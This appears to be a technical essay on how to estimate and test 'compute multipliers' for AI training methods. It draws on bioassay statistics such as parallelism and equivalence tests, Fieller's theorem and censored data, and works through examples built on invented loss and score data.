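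Benchmarks avoid the tokenizer problem but have two others. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, models trained on large parts of the internet often encounter the test questions there. Scores can also depend on whether a model follows the required format. In one of Schick and colleagues' tests, the models had to answer Spanish questions in English. GPT-3 scored 3.4%, mostly because it did not answer in English, while GPT-J scored 15.2%. When the questions were also in English, GPT-3 scored 24.7% and GPT-J 24.3%.

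The experimenter should name the benchmarks before seeing any results. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and to include a comparison with a larger model when it makes the technique look good.

### Equal tuning

Even with the right reference family, compute count and score, the multiplier can be wrong if one method has better settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step). The best values differ between methods and between model sizes. A badly tuned reference needs more compute than it should, which inflates the multiplier. With an exponent of 0.093, a reference whose loss above the irreducible level is 2% too high makes the multiplier about 24% too large.

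Gundlach and colleagues call this the burden of optimality. For their LSTM, they began with published settings that included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the exponent they later fitted for LSTMs, that is about the same improvement as training with eight times the compute. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning could narrow the gaps they report or even change how those gaps grow with scale.

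Such an error can last for years. Researchers long regarded the optimizer SGD as clearly inferior to another, Adam, for training Transformers, and some reported that SGD did not work at all. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimizer, varying the learning rate and momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over to the next. SGD matched Adam with 64 text sequences per batch but fell well behind with 1,024. In small-batch runs of models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SGD did better than Adam. When Gundlach and colleagues used the recommended momentum and a small batch, they measured a gap of only 1.67x between the two optimizers.

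The size of Adam's advantage over SGD depends on the batch size. Unlike SGD, Adam makes more progress per step with larger batches. At a fixed number of tokens, batches of 1,024 sequences allow a sixteenth as many steps as batches of 64. Small batches are slow on large clusters of chips, so Adam keeps a practical advantage that a comparison in FLOP alone would leave out.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in newer optimizers. The inventors of these optimizers had mostly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Many had used a baseline recipe from GPT-3. Changing only that recipe's learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. The researchers then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives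 separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

Giving both methods identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings can differ between methods. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that need tuning for a strong AdamW baseline, and recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget.

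Even with equal budgets, a comparison can favour a method's inventor, who knows where to look for good settings. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls this a familiarity advantage and suggests that it may explain some conflicting results. Lion's developers found that it beat AdamW, while the developers of Sophia, a rival optimizer, found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia was better than both.

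Careful outsiders can also disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports extensive tuning, but ranks an optimizer called Mars above another called Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, while the other team did its most thorough tuning with at most 100,000. A multiplier for an optimizer therefore needs a stated batch size as well as a stated amount of compute.

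Poor tuning can also change a curve's slope. If an experimenter tunes the reference at a small size and keeps those settings for larger models, the settings probably get worse as the models grow. The new method's advantage then appears to grow with scale even if the true curves are parallel.

### A design that could support the claim

Bioassay laboratories have long dealt with similar problems, and one of their precautions is to test a reference preparation alongside the new batch. Gaines Das and Robinson add that samples should not always occupy the same positions on the plate, because wells at the edge behave differently from wells in the centre. However, complete randomization can lengthen the delay between dosing the first and last wells. In AI training, the closest equivalent is to run both methods on the same hardware and software, with the same text, and to repeat the runs with different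 random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Repetition helps because a single run can be atypical. At very high learning rates, for example, Srećković and colleagues sometimes saw one run succeed where most failed.

Checkpoints from one training run are risky to use as separate points on a scaling curve because they share the same seed and settings, so one problem can affect them all. Laboratories face a similar risk when they prepare doses by diluting a sample repeatedly, since an early mistake affects every later dose and can make the dose-response curves of identical samples look non-parallel. Most training recipes also lower the learning rate towards the end, so a model halfway through a long run is worse than one that finished a run of half the length. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during this final phase. Gundlach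 and colleagues fitted their curves to the best points along training runs, so their very close fits are weaker evidence than equally close fits to the same number of separate finished runs would be.

Some laboratories include the same preparation twice under different codes, without telling the operators. The relative potency should then be 1, and any departure from 1 is a measure of the whole procedure's error. An AI developer could similarly ask a second team to tune and train the reference method as if it were new. Any difference between the two teams' results would include tuning errors, which can't be detected by repeating the training with different random seeds. The lower-bound shortcut failed an accidental test of this kind with plain GPT-J.

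A design that could support a claim of "worth 5x" would have these features:

- Both methods are trained at the same four or five compute budgets, covering at least two tenfold steps. A scaling law has three constants, so three points always fit it exactly and the fourth is the first real check.
- At every budget, each method gets its own best split between parameters and text, and its own settings, found with an equal search.
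- Every point is a finished run, with about three seeds per method.
- The compute count, the test text or benchmarks, and the size of the search are fixed in advance.

Wen and colleagues come close. Their four model sizes span almost two orders of magnitude of compute at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, although they had to extrapolate the settings for the largest size from the smaller ones.

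Such a study takes a lot of compute but is feasible. With five compute budgets, each about 3.2 times the one before, training two methods with three seeds each takes nearly nine times the compute of a single run at the largest budget. Tuning the learning rate as Gundlach and colleagues did, with eight short trials per size, adds the equivalent of a little over one more such run, for a total of about ten. Using a single seed at the largest budget reduces the total to about six. A developer willing to use 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run could carry out the full design with budgets up to about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute for the model it plans to build.

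## Testing whether two scaling curves are parallel

Fitted scaling curves are never exactly parallel. Differences between random seeds and small tuning errors slightly change each curve's slope, so an experimenter has to judge whether the difference in slope is more than noise and whether it is large enough to make a single multiplier inaccurate. Bioassay laboratories make the same judgement before they report a relative potency. They traditionally looked for evidence that the two curves are not parallel, but since the early 2000s several statisticians have argued that they should look for evidence that the curves are close to parallel. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

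### Fitting the curves twice

The traditional tests fit the same data twice, once requiring the two curves to have the same shape and differ only by a horizontal shift, and once letting each curve have its own shape. The second fit is always at least as close to the data because it has more constants to adjust. If the true curves are parallel, the improvement should be no larger than noise would explain.

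Most bioassay curves are S-shaped and have four constants: a lower plateau, an upper plateau, a steepness and the dose at the midpoint. Two separate curves therefore have eight constants, while the shared fit has five, because only the midpoints may differ. To measure how well a fit follows the data, the analyst squares the vertical distance from each measurement to its curve and adds up the squares. Calling this sum S, the F test uses the ratio

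F = [(S for the shared fit − S for the separate fit) / k] ÷ [S for the separate fit / (n − p)]

Here k is the number of extra constants in the separate fit (three), n is the number of measurements, and p is the total number of constants in that fit (eight). The numerator is the improvement per extra constant, and the denominator is the scatter that remains. Parallel curves usually give an F of around 1. The laboratory rejects parallelism if F is above a critical value that parallel curves exceed only 5% of the time.

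Kpamegan, a biostatistician at the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur, applied the test to five comparisons between a new formulation and its reference standard. In one comparison, the upper plateaus differed and F was 3.67. Parallel curves would produce a value that high about 4% of the time, so the sample failed. It had passed a simpler check then used in the industry, which compares only the steepness of the curves. Its score on that check was 6%, against a limit of 20%. The equivalent mistake with scaling curves would be to compare exponents and overlook a difference in irreducible loss.

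The chi-square test uses the same two fits, but the analyst divides each squared distance by the variance expected at that point before adding them up, as the software vendor Brendan explains in *Potency Assays with Partial Curves*. The test statistic is the difference between the two sums. The variance usually comes from earlier assays, so it does not depend on how well the curves fit the new data. In the F test, a poor fit makes the denominator larger and a pass more likely.

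### Why noisy data pass

Both tests assume that the curves are parallel unless the data show otherwise. A pass means only that any difference in slope was too small to detect with the data available, and with poor data even a large difference is hard to detect. A pass does not prove that the slopes are equal, although Gaines Das and Robinson note that people sometimes read it that way.

Suppose a careless team and a careful team each train five models per method, at budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, and compare the scaling exponents. The careless team's runs typically miss their fitted line by 2.3% of the loss above the irreducible level. It finds exponents of 0.090 and 0.108, which would change the multiplier fourfold over a thousandfold increase in compute. Yet the curves pass the test for being parallel, because F is 4.1, below the critical value of 5.99. The careful team's runs miss the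 line by only 0.1%, and it finds exponents of 0.090 and 0.092. These would change the multiplier by about 17% over the same range, which would matter to hardly any forecaster, but the curves fail the test because F is 20.

Hauck, Capen and colleagues (2005) described the same two problems in bioassay in *Assessing Parallelism Prior to Determining Relative Potency*. They noted that perfectly acceptable results may fail the test because the measurements are precise, and that obviously faulty ones may pass because the measurements are imprecise. They were revising the US Pharmacopeia's bioassay chapter, and their committee agreed unanimously that the method then in both the American and European pharmacopoeias was flawed.

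USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* distinguishes the producer's risk, that a good sample fails, from the consumer's risk, that a bad one passes. A significance test fixes the producer's risk, typically at 5%, but the consumer's risk then depends on how noisy the assay is. With compute multipliers, the producer is the developer who announces that a technique is "worth 5x" at every scale, and the consumer is the forecaster who relies on that claim. Under a significance test, the developer can pass most easily by training a few models badly, because the noisy results make it harder to detect that the curves aren't parallel.

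### A margin fixed in advance

Callahan and Sajjadi (2003) argued in *Testing the Null Hypothesis for a Specified Difference* that laboratories should test against a difference of a stated size instead of testing for equality. Two years later, Hauck and colleagues proposed the same kind of method, which they called equivalence testing, and USP now recommends it.

The laboratory first chooses a measure of how far the curves are from parallel, such as the ratio of their slopes. Then it sets an equivalence margin, the range of values that it will accept as harmless. After the experiment it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the measure, and it concludes that the curves are parallel only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If the true value lies outside the margin, the curves have at most a 5% chance of passing. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it combines two tests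 at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

The laboratory now has to show that the curves are similar enough, and noise makes this harder because it widens the interval. With a margin that lets the exponents differ by 10% either way, the two imaginary teams get the opposite verdicts:

| | Careless team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents | 0.090 and 0.108 | 0.090 and 0.092 |
| Change in the multiplier over three tenfold steps | 4x | 1.17x |
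| F test (critical value 5.99) | 4.1: passes | 20: fails |
| 90% interval for the ratio of exponents | 1.01 to 1.44 | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Equivalence test (margin 0.90 to 1.10) | fails | passes |

S-shaped curves need several such checks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of Parallelism Testing for Four-Parameter Logistic Model in Bioassays*, calculate the ratios between the two curves' upper plateaus, their slopes, and the distances between their upper and lower plateaus. All three ratios must fall within their limits. They note that some researchers suggest limits of 0.8 and 1.25. Faya, Rauk and colleagues (2020) instead use a single number, the total area between the two curves.

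The difficult part is choosing the margin. USP describes four ways. A laboratory can test the standard against itself many times and use the range of the differences as the margin, or use the range of their confidence intervals. It can also test known bad samples, such as degraded ones, and look for a value that separates their results from the standard's. Or it can work out how large a departure would matter for the product. The first two methods control the risk of failing good samples but not the risk of passing bad ones, and an imprecise assay may produce a margin so wide that nearly every sample passes. A proposed revision of USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* recommends more strongly that laboratories set margins by the effect on the logarithm of potency.

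Gaines Das and Robinson object to tolerating any departure whose cause is unknown. Two batches of a protein might differ in molecular weight by a fraction of a percent because of a single changed amino acid, and the size of that difference doesn't show whether the change is harmless or alters how the drug works. They also think that precise assays sometimes fail for good reason, since lower noise can reveal real differences that were previously hidden. If a batch fails only after the assay has improved, they would have the laboratory retest stored samples of earlier batches.

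This objection applies to scaling curves too, although less strongly. A forecaster who needs the multiplier to stay within a factor of two between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP can accept a small difference in exponents without knowing its cause. But they would need to know the cause before relying on the multiplier at 10²⁶ FLOP.

In *Parallelism in Practice*, Fleetwood, Bursa and Yellowlees (2015) compared the three tests on simulated assays, recording how often each test detected non-parallel curves and how often it wrongly rejected parallel ones. No test was best in every situation. On average, the chi-square and equivalence tests both did better than the F test, except when conditions varied considerably from one assay to the next. One likely reason for the exception is that a noise estimate from earlier assays becomes unreliable when assays vary so much. AI developers would often lack a reliable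 noise estimate too, because few of them have a long record of repeated comparisons.

### The bevacizumab standard

The World Health Organization's reference standard for bevacizumab, an antibody used against several cancers, is a real example of an equivalence rule. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* (Jia, Harikumar and colleagues, 2021) describes how 25 laboratories in 11 countries compared a candidate standard with other preparations. Some assays used living cells to measure how well the antibody neutralized VEGF, a protein that promotes blood vessel growth, and others measured how well it bound to VEGF.

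Two curves counted as parallel only if they were equivalent in upper plateau, distance between plateaus and steepness. Their midpoints could differ, since the shift between them is the potency. To set the limits for equivalence, the researchers sent every laboratory the candidate standard twice, under different codes. They calculated how much the curves of these identical samples differed on each plate, and set each limit at the 95th percentile of the differences. In the cell-based assays, one curve could be up to 1.55 times as steep as the other. In the binding assays, which were more precise, the limit was 1.29.

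USP warns that this method may reward imprecision, and the noisier assays did get the looser limit on steepness. Jia and colleagues say they meant their limits only as a common standard for the laboratories in the study, and that the limits might be too strict or too lenient for a particular laboratory's routine work.

A failed assay gave no potency for that sample. Where the curves passed, the researchers refitted them with a shared shape and calculated the potency from that fit. They left a laboratory's result for a sample out of the overall averages if it was based on fewer than three valid estimates. In 13 of the 29 sets of cell-based assays, more than a quarter of the assays were invalid. In one laboratory, the comparison product's curve differed in steepness from the candidate's, and only one valid estimate remained. That laboratory also found a potency of 0.77 between the two identical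 samples, and the researchers excluded it.

In the remaining results, the identical samples had a relative potency of 1.00 in the cell-based assays and 1.02 in the binding assays. The comparison product's relative potency was 0.85 and 0.88, respectively. The researchers separately measured its protein content at 87% of the candidate's, which agrees well with both figures. Compute multipliers seldom allow an independent check like this, because a training technique has no physical quantity to measure.

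Many studies still treat lines as parallel unless a test shows that they are not. Mancini, Caradonna and colleagues (2024), in *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, compared versions of a vaccine in mice. They calculated a relative potency unless they found that the lines were not parallel or not straight, in which case they made no comparison.

### A margin for scaling exponents

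With scaling curves, the margin can follow directly from the use that somebody will make of the multiplier. Suppose the two methods have the same irreducible loss, and let r be the new method's exponent divided by the reference method's. By the formula for unequal exponents, over D tenfold steps of the new method's compute the multiplier changes by a factor of

10^((r − 1) · D)

For the multiplier to grow by less than a factor of 2 over three tenfold steps in compute, (r − 1) · 3 must be less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so r must be below 1.10. The same calculation for a shrinking multiplier gives a lower limit of 0.90. The exponents must therefore agree to within about 10%. If the reference exponent is 0.093, the new method's must lie between about 0.084 and 0.102.

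Longer ranges and stricter users need narrower margins:

| Range over which the multiplier must hold | Margin for a change of at most 1.5x | Margin for a change of at most 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tenfold step | 18% | 30% |
| 2 tenfold steps | 9% | 15% |
| 3 tenfold steps | 6% | 10% |
| 6 tenfold steps | 3% | 5% |

The limits of 0.8 and 1.25 that some bioassay researchers suggest for the ratio of slopes would be far too loose here, because an exponent ratio of 1.25 would make the multiplier grow 5.6-fold over a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

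A margin of 10% is narrow compared with the spread of published exponents. Gundlach and colleagues collected several for Transformers, including values from 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues, depending on the set-up, and 0.154 from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which used a different tokenizer and training text. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found 0.093, using the same tokenizer as Porian and slightly different text.

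Suppose a forecaster took 0.093 from one of these studies as the reference method's exponent and 0.154 from another as the new method's. The multiplier given by the formula would then grow more than ninetyfold over three tenfold steps, although both studies trained Transformers. Even the two ends of Porian's range differ by 15%, enough to change the multiplier almost threefold over the same steps. Exponents are therefore comparable only if they come from matched set-ups.

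Confidence intervals from a single study do not reflect this spread. Gundlach and colleagues report 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 for their exponents, but they expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of dataset to cause more error than the fitting does.

### A worked example

The losses in this table are invented. A team trains five models with each method on the same text, with one run per budget, and assumes an irreducible loss of 1.9. The team wants to claim a single multiplier across three tenfold increases in compute, so before training it sets a margin of 0.90 to 1.10 for the ratio of exponents.

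| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, reference method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.133 | 2.974 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.019 | 2.843 |
| 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.891 | 2.779 |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2.785 | 2.675 |
| 1.0 × 10²² | 2.726 | 2.578 |

The team subtracts 1.9 from every loss, takes base-10 logarithms of both the result and the compute, and fits straight lines. Fitting each method separately gives exponents of 0.090 for the reference method and 0.097 for the new one, and the squared distances from the lines add up to 0.000356. Fitting both methods with one shared exponent gives an exponent of 0.093 and a sum of 0.000417.

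The separate fit has four constants, one more than the parallel fit, which leaves six of the ten measurements spare. So F = 0.000061 ÷ (0.000356 / 6), or about 1.03. Parallel lines would give an F of 1.03 or more about 35% of the time. Because F is below the critical value of 5.99, the curves count as parallel by the traditional standard, and the horizontal gap between them gives a multiplier of about 5.

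The equivalence test uses the ratio of the exponents, 1.08, and its 90% interval. Fieller's method, which allows for the error in both exponents, gives an interval from 0.93 to 1.25. The upper end is well outside the margin, so the team can't claim that the curves are parallel. Over three tenfold steps, the data are compatible with a multiplier that shrinks by more than a third or one that grows more than fivefold.

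The result of the chi-square test depends heavily on the noise estimate. The runs in the table typically deviate from their fitted lines by about 0.0077 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the team repeats some runs with new seeds and finds that they vary by only 0.003. The statistic is then 0.000061 / 0.003², or about 6.8, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects parallel curves. But with noise that small, the straight lines also fit far too badly to be right. Tuning errors at some of the budgets could explain the poor fit, and repeating runs with new seeds would not reveal them. The team should look for such errors before it draws any conclusion about the slopes.

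### Few runs, an uncertain floor and a narrow overlap

With this much scatter, the team in the example could not have passed the equivalence test even if the two exponents were identical, because its interval is 0.31 wide and the margin is only 0.20 wide. The failure therefore does not show that the curves are not parallel. The team can still state a multiplier for the compute levels it tested, but it cannot claim that the same multiplier holds throughout the range.

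If the true curves were exactly parallel, the team would need about five runs per method at each budget for an 80% chance of passing the test. This assumes that the scatter is independent from run to run, but tuning errors may not be. Spreading the five budgets over a 10,000-fold range of compute instead of a 100-fold range would halve the error in the exponents, which would otherwise take four times as many runs. But the largest models would then need 100 times as much compute, unless the team extended the range downwards to small models, which may behave differently.

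The interval leaves out error from uncertainty in the irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of this variation comes from differences in the text, but two analyses of the same DeepMind data gave 1.69 and 1.8. If the team in the example had used 1.7, its exponents would have been 0.0750 and 0.0785, with a ratio of 1.05. With 2.0, they would have been 0.100 and 0.110, with a ratio of 1.10, at the edge of the margin. Gundlach and colleagues saw little effect on their own exponents when they varied this constant, but their small models' losses were still more than 2 above it, and its exact value matters more as losses get closer to it.

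The team could estimate the irreducible loss from its own data, but with a separate value for each method, the fit would have six constants and leave only four spare measurements. An equivalence test would also need a margin for the difference in irreducible loss, as the bevacizumab study had limits for the plateaus. For curved fits like these, USP advises against the simple formulas for confidence intervals, because the intervals are less reliable than stated, and prefers methods such as resampling the data.

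The test is also limited by how much the two methods overlap in performance, because a multiplier compares models that perform equally well. In the example, the two largest new models are better than every reference model, and the two smallest reference models are worse than every new one. That leaves only three models per method in the range of losses that both methods reached. Each method covers two tenfold steps of compute, but with a multiplier of 5 the overlap is only about 1.3 steps. With a multiplier of 50 it would be 0.3, and the test would compare slopes measured almost entirely at different levels of performance. When a sample is very strong or weak, bioassay laboratories change its dilution and test it again. Similarly, an AI team can train larger reference models or smaller new ones.

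Even a clear pass gives no statistical assurance that the curves stay parallel beyond the tested range, and the effect of small errors in the exponents grows with distance from that range. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the compute levels of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since the LSTM. When they made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents a quarter smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the estimate ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

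## Estimating the multiplier and its uncertainty

Once two scaling curves have passed a test for being parallel, estimating the multiplier takes a single division. Suppose both curves are close to straight over the tested range. The reference method's performance is then a₀ + b·log C and the new method's is a₁ + b·log C, where b is the slope they share. A reference model with compute C₀ matches a new model with compute C₁ when a₀ + b·log C₀ = a₁ + b·log C₁. Rearranging gives

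log(C₀/C₁) = (a₁ − a₀) / b

The logarithm of the multiplier is the vertical gap between the lines divided by their slope. In the toy case, the gap is 7 points and the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the logarithm is 0.7 and the multiplier is 10^0.7, or about 5. For pretraining loss, the vertical axis is the logarithm of the loss above the irreducible level, and the slope is the scaling exponent. In the invented experiment with ten training runs, the new method's points lie 0.066 below the reference method's on average and the shared exponent is 0.093, so the multiplier is about 5.1.

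### Why a flat curve magnifies errors

Dividing the gap by the slope also divides the gap's error by the slope. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, meaning it typically misses the true value by about that much. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. The table compares the toy case with a technique that is also worth 5x, but on a benchmark near its ceiling, where ten times the compute adds only 3 points. In both cases, the slope is taken as known exactly.

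| | Toy case | Near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold increase in compute | 10 | 3 |
| Gain from the technique, in points | 7 | 2.1 |
| Standard error of the log multiplier | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Multiplier | 5x | 5x |
| 95% interval | 1.4x to 18x | 0.07x to 350x |

The toy estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3.6 in either direction, and the estimate near the ceiling by a factor of 70. At the low end of the wider interval, the new method would need 14 times as much compute as the reference method. Halving the slope doubles the error in the logarithm of the multiplier, which squares the uncertainty factor.

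A standard error of 2 points is somewhat too large for a benchmark near its ceiling, because scores close to 100% vary less from one set of questions to another. But as the score rises from 50% to 95% on a typical S-shaped curve, the slope falls by a factor of 5.3 and the sampling error by a factor of only 2.3, so the error in the log multiplier still more than doubles.

Both intervals are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so as multiples they extend further above the estimate than below it. Pharmacologists also use the logarithmic scale when they have few data. In *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015) suggest that analysts with fewer than about 15 to 20 measurements may do better to estimate the logarithm of a drug's half-maximal dose than the dose itself, because the errors are then closer to a normal distribution.

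### When the slope is uncertain too

In practice, the slope is estimated from a handful of training runs, so it also has error. The multiplier therefore depends on a ratio of two noisy numbers, and estimates of such ratios are unreliable if the denominator might be close to zero. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) gives relative potency as one example and recommends a classic solution, Fieller's theorem.

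Let d be the measured gap, b the measured slope and ρ the true log multiplier. The true gap is ρ times the true slope, so d − ρb would be zero if there were no measurement error. The interval therefore consists of every value of ρ for which d − ρb is no further from zero than chance would explain:

(d − ρb)² ≤ t² · [SE(d)² + ρ² · SE(b)²]

SE stands for standard error, and t is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, 1.96 for large samples and more for small ones. The formula assumes that the errors in d and b are unrelated, as they are when both methods use the same compute budgets; otherwise the bracket needs a further term for their covariance. Solving the quadratic gives the two limits,

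{ R ± (t/b) · √[(1 − g) · SE(d)² + R² · SE(b)²] } / (1 − g)

where R = d/b is the estimate and g = (t · SE(b) / b)². The quantity g measures how well the runs have established that the slope is not zero. In the toy case, it has these effects:

| Standard error of the slope (slope = 10) | g | 95% interval for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4x to 18x |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.4x to 32x |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.4x to 100x |
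| 4 | 0.61 | 1.4x to 3,100x |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.4x to 10³⁵x |
| 6 | 1.38 | no finite interval |

When g reaches 1, the slope's 95% interval includes zero. A reference method with zero slope never catches up, however much compute it gets, so the data no longer put an upper limit on the multiplier. A standard error of 6 is easy to reach. Estimating the slope from two reference models with a threefold difference in compute, each measured with a standard error of 2 points, gives almost exactly that. With few runs, a smaller standard error is enough to make the interval include zero. With only three residual degrees of freedom, t is 3.18 and a standard error of 3.2 is enough.

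An unbounded result can still exclude some multipliers. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) distinguishes this case from one in which nothing is excluded. In the last row of the table, the gap of 7 points is clearly above zero but the slope is not, and the formula excludes only multipliers between about 1/6,000 and 1.3. Values below 1/6,000 would require a reference method that gets worse with more compute. An analyst who is sure that this doesn't happen can report "at least 1.3x". If the gap were 2 points instead of 7, neither the gap nor the slope would be clearly above zero, and the formula would exclude nothing.

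Many analysts use simpler formulas that always give a finite interval. The most common, the delta method, replaces the ratio with a linear approximation. For the last row it gives 0.5x to 49x, which looks imprecise but usable. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives a finite interval can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level allows. Ordinary resampling of the ratio has the same problem, but resampling the standardized value of d − ρb avoids it. The delta method works very well when the slope is many times its standard error.

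It is better to average the gaps and slopes across random seeds and then divide once than to calculate a log multiplier for each seed and average the results. Ratios with a noisy denominator have such extreme outliers that averaging them may not make the estimate more precise. A team should also publish the comparisons that don't give finite intervals. According to Franz, if it leaves them out, the published intervals could contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time.

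Fieller's theorem also assumes normally distributed errors. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) derives intervals for small samples without this assumption, but the intervals are guaranteed only for confidence levels up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

In the ten-run experiment on loss, the exponent is 27 times its standard error and g is below 0.01. The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 3.7x to 7.1x, far narrower than the interval in the toy case, because the runs follow their fitted lines closely and all ten contribute to the estimate. The estimate describes the average multiplier over the tested range, since the experiment could not show that the curves were parallel.

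### What the standard errors should include

A benchmark score varies with the choice of questions. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the standard error is 2 points with 600 questions and 3.5 points with 200. If both models answer the same questions, part of this error cancels in the gap between their scores, because a set that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. With 600 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard error of the gap falls from 2.8 points to 2.0, and the toy interval narrows to between 2x and 12x.

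Random seeds add an error that only more training runs can reduce, however many questions the test has. If scores also vary by 1.5 points from one training run to the next, each score has a total standard error of 2.5 points. Without the benefit of shared questions, the interval in the toy example then runs from 1.0x to 25x, so the data barely rule out that the technique has no effect.

Combining many benchmarks into a capability index does not remove the error either. The data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a ten-point gain on that index took ten times the compute, the two ends of the interval would differ by a factor of almost five in effective compute.

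Besides a method, models from the same family often share training text, software and tuning choices, so a mistake in any of these shifts all of their results together. If the errors of five related models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent models. Treating them as five independent models makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7.

Bioassay laboratories have the same problem when they reuse old reference data. *Applying historical data in a nonlinear mixed-effects model* (Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) analyses 59 studies that the drug maker Novo Nordisk ran over 15 years to compare new forms of insulin with human insulin. The protocol hardly changed and the rat strain stayed the same, yet the half-maximal dose of human insulin still typically varied by about 13% between studies. The researchers gave each study its own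 random shift and estimated the size of these shifts from the data. With the shifts included, older results could replace between 23% and 51% of the control rats in the two studies they examined closely, without losing precision.

An AI developer could save training runs by reusing an old reference curve. It would first have to repeat some reference runs with its current software and training text to measure how much the curve shifts between rounds of experiments.

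### Interpolation and extrapolation

If a new model's score lies between the scores of two reference models, the analyst can estimate the multiplier by interpolating, and almost any smooth curve fitted to the reference models gives the same estimate. If the new model beats every reference model, the analyst has to extrapolate, and the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the curve beyond the data.

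Suppose the developer in the toy case has trained reference models only at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, where they scored 50% and 60%. Three common curves pass through both points: a straight line, an S-shaped logistic curve, and a power law for the logarithm of accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the power law accurately described several popular benchmarks when the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed. The table shows how much compute the reference method would need to match three scores.

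| Score to match | Straight line | Logistic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 67% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 81% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.0 × 10²⁶ |

For a score of 55%, the three curves agree to within 4%. At 67%, the multiplier for a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP ranges from 5.0x to 6.3x depending on the curve, and at 81% the curves differ by a factor of six. A standard error doesn't include this disagreement, because it measures only the scatter around one chosen curve. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several curves and report the spread. Krajewski and colleagues found that fitting accuracy directly to the training budget extrapolates better than the traditional method of predicting pretraining loss first and then accuracy from that loss, but a curve that extrapolates well for one family of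 models may not do so for another.

Because the ten-run experiment uses interpolation, its multiplier barely depends on the assumed irreducible loss. Raising that loss from 1.7 to 2.0 increases the fitted exponents by more than a third, but the multiplier stays at 5.1x because the gap on the logarithmic scale grows in almost the same proportion as the exponents.

Such choices affect estimates more when the data come from published models rather than controlled experiments. The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that researchers estimate the speed of this fall from a small amount of non-experimental data, using statistical assumptions that may well be wrong. With weaker assumptions, some of the estimates could shift almost tenfold.

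### Results that are only lower bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to extrapolate can report only a lower bound on the multiplier. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the new model must beat the larger reference model by about 4.7 points to support that bound with 95% confidence.

An average that leaves out such bounds, or counts them as exact values, is too low. Suppose five teams measure the same technique and report 3x, 5x, 8x, "more than 10x" and "more than 10x". Leaving out the bounds discards the largest gains and gives an average of 4.9x (calculated on the logarithmic scale). Counting each bound as exactly 10x gives 6.5x, which is still too low.

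Statisticians call such results censored, and routinely handle them in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. They choose the distribution that makes all the results, taken together, most probable. In this calculation, an exact result contributes the probability of its value, and a lower bound contributes the probability of any value above it. For the five teams, the best-fitting normal distribution of log multipliers has a mean corresponding to about 8x. This figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, because there are only five results and two of them could lie anywhere above 10x.

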